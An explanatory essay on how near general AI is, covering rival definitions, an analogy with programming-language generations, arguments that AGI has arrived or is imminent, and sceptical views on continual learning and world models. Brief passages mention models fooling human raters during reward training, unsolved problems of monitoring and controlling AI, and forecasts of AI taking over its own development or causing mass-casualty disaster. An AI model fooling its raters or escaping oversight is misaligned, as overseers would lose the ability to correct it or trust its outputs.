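# Is General AI Near? The Main Views, the Evidence, and the Analogy with Programming-Language Generations

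## What general AI means, and what a generation of programming languages is

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers, company heads and forecasters disagree about how near it is. Some think it already exists, some expect it within a few years, and some think it is decades away. Others doubt there will ever be a particular day when it arrives. People in this debate sometimes make a comparison with the history of programming, in which programmers moved from machine code to assembly language and then to high-level languages. They came to do most of their work in each new kind of language, while the older kinds stayed in use.

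People who disagree about whether general AI is near are looking at the same systems, so part of their disagreement must be about what the term means. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted, though candidates have existed for decades. The Society's list includes Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests conversation, and the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system could pass either test and fail the other badly.

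The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. In the 1990s, the term was used by a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines, when admitting that could make someone look like a crank. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, many people now use it to mean intelligence beyond the human level, or even consciousness. How general a system is and how good it is are separate matters. A pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

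### The systems people are arguing about

Current systems are large language models and the agents built on them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Training begins with a program showing the network a passage of text up to some point. The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every piece of a word). The program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over a large part of what people have put on the internet.

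The network needs some physics to predict the next word after "At the top of Everest, water boils at". Musser says this task takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by trial and reward. In the second step, they let the model make many attempts at a problem whose solution a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. They then adjust the model's numbers to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. Where no automatic check exists, developers can use people's ratings of the answers instead, though ratings are slower to collect and raters are easier to fool.

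By itself, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a program, the harness does so and gives the model the result, and the model then writes its next step. An agent is a model that uses tools in this way to work towards a goal over many steps. The model's numerical parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can use what it found out the day before only if the harness kept a note of it. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning, with lasting effect, after release, is one of the things that sceptics say is missing.

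### The definitions behind the forecasts

The best-known definition is OpenAI's. Its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes programs that need constant human help. The rest of the definition depends on "most", but the charter does not specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages, and it does not mention physical work. A system would have to do some physical work, such as cooking, nursing or building, to cover most jobs, but one that does none might cover more than half of wages in a rich country. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restates the company's mission without defining AGI.

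Even the modest phrase "match humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks and which humans, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events), specifies both. For the AGI question in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. This is a far higher bar than OpenAI's. A system that outdid nine in ten accountants, programmers and translators, but not nine in ten trial lawyers, would fail. The forecasting firm FutureSearch used a definition between these two when it compared several researchers who keep revising their published dates for AGI. Its definition requires machines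 to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, has two much-quoted questions, and both replace the general description with a short list of tests. The easier one now asks about "weakly general AI". An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass:

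- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots;
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

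The game tests how quickly a system picks up something new, while the other three test what it can already do.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system", and its tests need only be passable by some humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors it, reproduces the conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify it as a machine. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields. Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject, while the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has only the average. The system must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try and, given suitable robot hands and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. Both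 questions require one unified system that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question, which rules out a collection of specialised programs joined together. For both, a credible statement from the developers can replace a demonstration.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, finds the harder question both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so the model car condition could delay the date until long after AI has learned to do office work. But none of the four conditions involves working for weeks on one project or having a new scientific idea, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. I see nothing in the question's wording that answers the second complaint.

 

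Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers when general AI will arrive, wording the question in two ways. One version asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Both include physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Respondents put the second date decades after the first, which puzzles 80,000 Hours because an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have pictured a world that still wants human priests, or they may not have thought the two questions through. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging the two sets of answers into one estimate.

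Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" replace the single threshold with a series of levels, so an answer to whether a system is AGI has to specify a level. The AGI Society notes that the scheme separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its performance. Breadth is either narrow or general, and general means a wide range of non-physical tasks. Performance ranges from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled adult, through "expert", the 90th percentile of skilled adults, to "superhuman".

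| Definition | How much it covers | How well | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, with high autonomy | Not mentioned |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, within a cost limit | Left out |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four tests | Easy for a typical college-educated person | None |
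| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Four tests | Within reach of some humans | One model car |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Every task | Better than people, with cost counted | Included |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Every occupation | Better than people, with cost counted | Included |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of tasks | Graded by level | Left out |

A system that could do every desk job would meet the definition of general AI used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but not that of the harder Metaculus question, which also requires a robot that can build the car. Two forecasters who agree on everything that will happen in the next ten years can therefore give very different dates for general AI because they define it differently.

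### Five generations of programming languages

Programmers, and the people who sell them software, sort programming languages into five generations. The labels are loose, and "first-generation" and "second-generation" came into use only after "third-generation", but they reflect how much a person has to spell out. Adding the numbers 12, 7, 30, 5 and 21, which total 75, can serve as an example.

The first generation is machine code, the bare numbers that a processor executes. For the 6502, the eight-bit processor of the Apple II home computer, the job looks like this, in base sixteen:

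```
A9 00 A2 05 18 7D 00 03 CA D0 F9 8D 06 03
```

A9 00 puts zero into the register the processor uses for addition, and A2 05 sets a counter to five. 18 clears any carry from an earlier sum, 7D 00 03 adds a number from the list, and CA lowers the counter by one. D0 F9 jumps back seven places unless the counter has reached zero. The last three numbers store the total. The programmer has to decide where everything goes in memory, count the places for the jump, and remember that a total above 255 will not fit. If she adds an instruction inside the loop, the jump will be wrong until she counts the places again herself.

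Assembly language, the second generation, puts names in place of the numbers:

```
LIST  = $0301
TOTAL = $0306
      LDA #0
      LDX #5
NEXT  CLC
      ADC LIST-1,X
      DEX
      BNE NEXT
      STA TOTAL
```

Each of the last seven lines stands for one machine instruction, and a program called an assembler turns them into the fourteen numbers above. The assembler now works out the length of the jump and fills in the addresses. The programmer still chooses every step, and the program still runs only on this family of processors.

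With the third generation, the high-level languages, the processor drops out of sight. In the style of early Fortran:

```
      TOTAL = 0
      DO 10 I = 1, 5
   10 TOTAL = TOTAL + A(I)
```

The second line repeats the statement labelled 10 for each value of I from 1 to 5. A compiler, a program that translates a high-level language into machine code, picks the registers and lays out the memory. A different compiler can translate the same three lines for a very different computer. The programmer supplies the method, which is to start at zero, go through the list, and add each number.

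SQL, the usual language for questioning databases, belongs to the fourth generation. If the numbers sit in the AMOUNT column of a table called PAYMENTS, one line is enough:

```
SELECT SUM(AMOUNT) FROM PAYMENTS;
```

An SQL query doesn't need a loop or the length of the list. The programmer describes the result she wants, and the database determines the steps for getting it and their order. In exchange, she can write fewer kinds of programs. SQL is very good for querying tables, but it would be a poor choice for writing a flight simulator.

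The fifth-generation label stands for languages in which one states only the problem. Prolog is the usual example, though some writers file it under the fourth:

```
sum([], 0).
sum([X|Rest], Total) :- sum(Rest, Part), Total is Part + X.
```

The first line defines the total of an empty list as 0, and the second defines the total of any other list as its first number plus the total of the rest. Given the query `sum([12,7,30,5,21], T)`, the Prolog system applies these two definitions to get T = 75. The program consists almost entirely of a description of what a total is, but the programmer still has to know how Prolog will compute it. If she swaps the two conditions at the end of the second line, the description means the same, but the program stops with an error because Prolog reaches the addition before it has found the total of the rest.

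Someone could give the same job to an agent by writing, "Add up the March payments and tell me if anything looks wrong." An agent of late 2026 would probably open the file, find the right column, write and run a few lines of Python, and report the total, perhaps noting that one invoice appears twice. The person has supplied only a purpose, so the agent has to work out the rest, including decisions the person may not have known were needed, such as whether a refund counts as a negative payment and whether "March" refers to the invoice or to the transfer.

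Instructing an agent in English resembles another step up in generation, except that English has no equivalent of Fortran's written definition. That definition lets anyone establish whether a compiler has translated a program correctly. An agent given the same English request twice may take two different approaches. The person no longer writes the method and has to check the result instead. The earlier generations also remain in use, since Python is a third-generation language and everything it does ends up as machine code.

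### Distance, speed and direction

A forecast of when general AI will arrive depends on how far current systems are from it, how fast they are improving, and whether the current approach can reach it at all.

How far away general AI is depends on how it is defined, as the model car shows. If AI spreads gradually, as some expect, there is no single distance, because each kind of work has its own. The speed of progress is easier to measure, at least on tests, but predicting a date also requires an estimate of the distance and a reason to think the pace will hold.

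There is a deeper disagreement about whether AI is heading in the right direction, and Musser reports a clear example. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a broader range of abilities. If he is right, AI has been heading in the right direction for years. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would have read far less than a person and would reason better. Improvements in language models would not necessarily answer that objection. People who share it tend to expect that general AI will need a new approach, as different from today's language models as those were from what came before.

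An assembler can become faster and more convenient every year without becoming a compiler, so the rate at which assemblers improved would have been a poor way to predict when Fortran would arrive. But IBM's programmers wrote the first Fortran compiler in assembly language. Similarly, even if current AI systems can't be developed into general AI, people may still use them to build it.

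## The view that general AI is here or a few years away

Some people say that current systems are already general AI, which is a claim about what the term covers. Others say that general AI does not exist yet but is only a few years away, a forecast that later events could prove wrong.

### The argument that it has already arrived

The fullest case for the claim comes from four professors at the University of California San Diego, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment that the journal *Nature* invited, answer yes. Their reasoning, as Erika Johnson reports it for the University of California, goes roughly like this:

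1. Individual people have general intelligence, so any standard that would deny it to them is too high.
2. General intelligence takes breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. It also takes depth, meaning strong performance in those fields.
3. No person can do everything, and even experts make mistakes in their own speciality. Perfection and universal mastery are therefore not required.
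4. The human brain is only one possible design, so a machine does not have to work the way people do. It does not have to surpass them either, since that would be superintelligence.
5. People judge one another's intelligence by what they do, and harder tasks give stronger evidence. Machines deserve the same treatment.
6. Current language models do the things that would count as proof in a person. They therefore have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

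For the fifth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They claim only that current models have reached the lower two. Their claim about conversation has good support. Another San Diego group found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

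AI may now have produced its first top-tier result. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, in November that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If mathematicians agree that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the proof belongs in the top tier, though it is in a single field and Claude had a human partner.

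Chen and colleagues answer most objections by arguing that they would apply to some people too. Critics say that language models make things up, but people have false memories and still do valuable work. Critics also say that the models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. However, Hawking grew up with a healthy body, so his example shows only that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, not whether it can form without movement.

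Other critics call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine their training text without understanding it and so must fail on truly new problems. This claim can at least be tested, and a model that solves a problem nobody has solved before is evidence against it. But Bergen, one of the four, concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

The argument works best against people who demand too much of general AI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chen and colleagues could accept this and still keep their argument. They point out that an octopus can control each of its eight arms independently,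 and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't.

This argument works less well against someone who asks only for what ordinary people can do. People are general partly because they can learn to do things they are bad at. An accountant can't argue a case in court, but she could have gone to law school. Chen and colleagues include "instant learning" among the unfair demands that industry leaders make of machines. Nobody learns law instantly, but people retain what they learn, while a current model normally keeps only what its harness has stored.

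Their conclusion is also weaker than what most forecasters mean by general AI, which is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. No single person can do that much, so a system could be as general as any individual and still be far from able to take over most office jobs. Someone who accepts all six steps can consistently expect general AI in the forecasters' sense to be decades away.

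The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the professors, questions whether "human-level intelligence" is one thing. It argues that the term is better understood as a mix of related abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a mix for a single quantity. If so, the answer to the professors' question is yes in one sense and no in another. This doesn't weaken the evidence in their tiers, but it makes their subtitle, "The evidence is clear", hard to defend.

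### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman claimed less than the headlines suggested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he gave his personal view at the press briefing on 3 September and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Fortune (2026), he also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he would not commit to one of the three.

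His main reason was computer use. For about two years, an agent could work with a piece of software only if someone had written a connector for it, and a lot of software has no interface for a connector to use. A model that reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program that a person can. This is a reasonable argument that agents can take on a wider range of tasks, since much office work consists of moving between programs that nobody designed to work together. It gives little evidence of how well agents do those tasks.

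Brockman also responded to the view that a model must learn continually to count as general AI. He cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and he regards the mechanism as a detail. He said that two years earlier, people expected models would need to take in enormous amounts of text at once, but letting them write notes to themselves had turned out to go "unreasonably far". His company builds these systems, and he gave no figures to support the claim.

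The AGI Society complained that neither man named a definition or a test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) argues that only Huang gave no definition, since Brockman was using OpenAI's own description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". But Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that this description doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. The complaint is still right in substance, because no result could show that Astra had failed to meet OpenAI's description.

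The AGI Society warns that achievements spread across several systems do not show that any one of them is general. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

Huang has declared the arrival of AGI more than once, by different measures. In March 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had already happened (Fortune, 2026). Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to TechSpot, Huang thought an AI could run such a company, but not Nvidia. On an earnings call in the summer, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, although AGI is by definition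 not limited to certain tasks. He gave no measure in his 6 September post about Astra.

Altman has been less enthusiastic about the term "AGI" than his company's president. On a podcast shortly before the Astra launch, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term", though he conceded that AGI was "sort of" here, or close. He thinks declaring AGI would have no significance.

### The argument from what drives progress

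Forecasts that general AI was a few years away became common among heads of AI companies in the winter of 2024–25. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated three to five years, down from perhaps ten the previous autumn. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected powerful capabilities within two or three years. Amodei's range ends in January 2028 and Hassabis's in January 2030, so neither forecast has been proven wrong.

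Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, had begun to succeed on problems with checkable answers. People who argue that general AI is near see this as one of several inputs that are all growing at once.

The largest is computing power. The computation used to train a leading model has grown more than fourfold a year. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about twelvefold yearly growth in "effective" computing power.

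By this measure, about 300,000 times as much went into GPT-4 as into GPT-2. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs in 2019, while GPT-4 could pass many school and university exams in 2023. At a growth rate of twelvefold a year, another jump of that size would take about five years (12⁵ is roughly 250,000) and arrive around 2028.

Reinforcement learning adds to this because a model can produce its own training material. Its successful attempts help to train the next model, which solves harder problems and so produces material for the model after it. The reinforcement learning stage that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 probably cost only about $1 million, and a large company could spend a thousand times as much.

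Models can also work longer on each problem. Earlier models lost track of a problem after the equivalent of about a minute of work, while the first models trained to reason could use about an hour. OpenAI found that its first such model, o1, kept getting more accurate on coding problems when given up to 100 times the usual computing time. Better agent software then lets models use long chains of reasoning to complete whole tasks.

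These inputs can't keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030. Chips improve by only about 35% a year, so quadrupling computing power each year takes about three times as many chips, unless training runs get longer. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If that number tripled every year, a single training run in 2030 would need over eight million.

Money would also run short. A company with yearly profits of $50–100 billion can afford a training run that costs $10 billion, but two years of tripling would bring the cost to $90 billion. The number of capable researchers can't keep multiplying either. So by about 2030, either AI will be good enough to speed up its own development, or progress will slow considerably. If this argument is right, general AI is more likely to arrive in any given year before 2030 than in any given year of the following decade.

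Much of the argument is based on measurements. The past growth in computing power is well documented, although companies now publish less. For example, Brockman gave the number of chips behind Astra but would not discuss its design. Improvements in algorithms are harder to measure, and some of the best evidence for the tenfold figure comes from image recognition, not language. Researchers have also repeatedly found that test scores rise steadily with computing power.

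The predicted date, however, depends on an extrapolation, because nobody has a formula that converts computing power into the share of human work a system can do. A 300,000-fold increase in computing power took language models from producing rambling text to passing exams. Even if another such increase happens on schedule, whether it would enable them to run a department is a guess.

How far reinforcement learning can extend is just as uncertain. People who expect general AI soon think that skills learned on checkable problems will carry over to other fields, and they can point to o1, which also improved at legal reasoning. They usually concede that AI might remain a tool if it never learns to handle poorly defined work that depends on a lot of context. For example, when a manager decides which of six unhappy customers to visit first, it takes months to see whether she chose well, so a model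 trained on such decisions would get feedback just as late.

In this argument, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was a future development. By September 2026, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, the shortage of human researchers matters less than it seemed to, and the slowdown around 2030 may not come, though the limits on chips and electricity would remain.

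### The forecasters who changed their minds in November 2026

Two months later, several well-known forecasters moved their dates sharply closer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three people who had become much more alarmed:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would be happening "in 2027 after all".
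- Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.
- Ajeya Cotra, of the research group METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. Croxton (2026) reported the same shift in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by Defense One, a military news site.

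In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, AI takes over its own development in 2027, though he personally expected this somewhat later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by the turn of the year his estimate was around 2030, because progress was slower than in the scenario. Eleven months later his estimate had returned to 2027.

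These people changed their minds mainly because of a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models explained most of the difference. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each advance can come sooner than the last, and someone who has been extending a steady trend will have predicted too late a date for general AI.

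Karthik Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer, but he soon grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that an AI at least equal to top experts in virtually every cognitive task will exist by the end of 2027. It assumes that superhuman AI researchers would reach that level without much further trouble. People who expect later dates dispute this assumption because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields, which nobody can collect by running more experiments on a computer. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

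In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks that the forecasters moved in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along, so he thinks METR's findings should not have surprised people. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when he puts the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. Both criticisms seem fair. A report that mostly confirmed what the companies had already claimed should not have moved a careful forecast by three years.

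These forecasters also did not reach their conclusions independently. They were reacting largely to the same report, Cotra works for the group that wrote it, and she and Christiano are married. Mother Jones found that even within their circle, most people think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Commercial interest and the calls to slow down

Nvidia earns money from every large training run. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion of shares in its customers, according to The Next Web. Huang's post announcing AGI also mentioned that 400,000 more chips were on the way. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suspects that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

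These interests gave both men reason to make the announcements whether or not they were true, so the announcements are weak evidence. But the interests don't show that the claims are false. Chen and colleagues don't sell chips, and their argument has to be judged on its premises.

Several of the people who expect general AI soon are also calling for caution or legislation that would cost their companies money. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. He argued that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Altman shared the essay and called it important. Amodei published a second part to his September essay. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, it sets out what AI legislation should contain and lists steps Anthropic has taken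 on its own. Christiano wants a pause until safety has caught up.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen had called for delay months before the November report. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they would like superintelligence to be developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

A call for restraint can also serve a company, for instance if the resulting rules hold back its rivals too, but it is an unusual way to advertise a product. Kokotajlo quit his job at OpenAI before he began issuing warnings. Commercial interest probably distorts the debate more through what companies withhold. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report because, it said, competitors could have used it to speed up their own research. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that did most to bring the forecast dates forward, and METR can re-examine it only while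 Anthropic allows it access.

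## The view that something essential is still missing

Many people who don't expect general AI soon agree that current systems are improving fast, but doubt that the improvement covers everything general AI needs. Some think the current approach is right but developers still have to add certain abilities, above all continual learning. Others think language models won't become general AI at any size, so it will require a new approach. Neither view alone implies a date, because finding the missing part could take two years or fifty.

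### Abilities that current systems lack

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that general AI was about a decade away. He said that his impressions averaged out to ten years (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*). Fortune (2025) reported his estimate as at least a decade.

Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or an intern. He said nobody would hire one yet because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, couldn't operate a computer properly, and couldn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He based his ten-year estimate on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions about AI succeed or fail, not on a calculation.

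Karpathy had also watched the field try things too early. Around 2013, researchers began to train agents by trial and reward on Atari video games, and much of the field worked on games for several years, which he considers a misstep. At OpenAI he worked on agents that had to operate web pages with a mouse and keyboard. This was also too early, because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward and so has little to learn from. Computer use became practical only when developers could build it on top of a language model. He suspects that today's agents may also lack a component that has to come first.

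One thing that may be missing is a way to turn experience into lasting knowledge. Karpathy says a language model's parameters hold a "hazy recollection" of its training text, like a person's memory of a book read a year ago. He compares the context window, which is all the text the model can take in at once, to what a person has in mind at the moment. Patel illustrated the difference with a version of Meta's Llama 3. Its parameters store about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, while the model keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context window, some 35 million times as much. This is why a model answers questions about a chapter far better when the chapter is in its context window.

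But the context window starts empty in every new session. Karpathy thinks that some process during sleep moves what people learned that day into long-term memory, and that language models have no equivalent. He suggested that a model could review what happened in a session, turn it into training data, and use that to update a small part of its parameters, perhaps separately for each user.

Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, but he thinks it does so crudely, because it rewards every step in a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Steve Newman (2025) points out that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because each attempt yields about one bit of information, success or failure. That is workable when an attempt takes a minute, but a model learning to run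 month-long projects would get about one bit a month.

Karpathy also based his later date on his experience with coding agents. He had just spent more than a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple version of ChatGPT from scratch, and the agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the models kept suggesting the standard one instead. They handled code that appears often on the internet well but struggled with code that nobody had written before. AI research needs a lot of new code, so he did not expect AI to speed up its own development soon.

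Fourteen months later, this reason has weakened the most. According to METR's November report, AI models are already speeding up development at Anthropic, and agents now use computers well enough that Brockman bases his claim about AGI on that ability. Continual learning is still on Karpathy's list, but progress on the other items should bring his date closer, unless he had assumed those would be easy.

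### Learning on the job

Patel had centred his own case for later dates on continual learning. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he compared trying to improve a language model by rewriting its instructions to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

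The interview with Karpathy includes the example of a woman who runs a business for ten years before finding out whether it has succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, but not by becoming slightly more or less likely to repeat every decision she made.

Patel also raised the most hopeful reply, that a model might learn to carry knowledge from one session to the next if developers rewarded it for results that depended on many sessions. Language models learned to pick up patterns from examples in the context window in the same way, because it helped them predict text and not because anyone programmed them to. Karpathy was doubtful, since a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same point. Patel said he had no basis for guessing whether the problem would take 5, 10 or 50 years to solve.

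Developers could keep training a model after its release, but this creates other problems. A network that learns a new task tends to lose its skill at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Someone also has to decide which parts of a day's work are worth learning from. Newman adds that a model learning on the job from an accountant would also learn clients' secrets, which developers would have to remove before sharing its knowledge with other copies. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. It argues that past research concentrated on the wrong problems. If so, slow progress in the past is weak evidence that the remaining problems are hard.

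OpenAI's leaders have differed on how much continual learning matters. Newman reports that Altman, at the press briefing for GPT-5 in August 2025, said AGI would come when AI could learn continuously. A year later, Brockman was satisfied with notes as a substitute. Patel shortened his forecast in November 2026, although models still don't learn the way the saxophone student in his example should. A forecaster can shorten his forecast because AI research is speeding up, even if the problem he worried about remains unsolved.

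### Something missing that nobody can name

Newman, a programmer who helped to create what became Google Docs, is less sure what the gap is. "I dunno what's missing, but something is," he wrote. He considered memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but found each debatable as an explanation. ChatGPT, for example, has a form of memory. He was convinced something was missing because AI still couldn't do many things, even though those things were getting harder to describe.

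The clearest difference he found was how much practice people and machines need. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had driven for millions of hours and were still progressing towards motorways and snow. He thinks a current model in an office is always like an employee in her first hour on the job. A new employee is slow in that hour too, but she soon learns where things are and whom to ask.

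Newman doubts that splitting a large project into small tasks avoids this problem. When he finishes one part of a program, he understands the whole problem slightly better, and after twenty such gains he may rethink the design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, no agent accumulates those gains.

To explain why the gap is hard to name, he recalls the yearly film show at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. Each year's films had something new, such as shadows, diffuse light or hair that moved properly. The previous year's films had looked real to him until he saw what they lacked. Similarly, people may only notice what Astra is missing when a later model has it.

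This is a sensible warning against declaring the work finished, but a poor basis for predicting when general AI will arrive, since no result can refute a claim about an unnamed gap. One of Newman's points could be tested. He argued that if language models learn quickly from a few examples in their context window, as people often say, they should be good at ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a couple of examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original set. Newman had also suggested that examples might just remind a model of ideas it already had from training, and a high score on these puzzles doesn't rule that out.

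### Why language models might never get there

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language is the wrong place to start. A language model learns from people's descriptions of the world, which omit most of what a small child knows about how objects behave. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes building AI around a world model, a part of the system that predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. The system would plan by testing actions in this model before taking them. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the next second of a video, but a driver needs to know only that the tree will stay where it is. LeCun therefore wants networks that predict a summary of the next scene and leave out unpredictable details.

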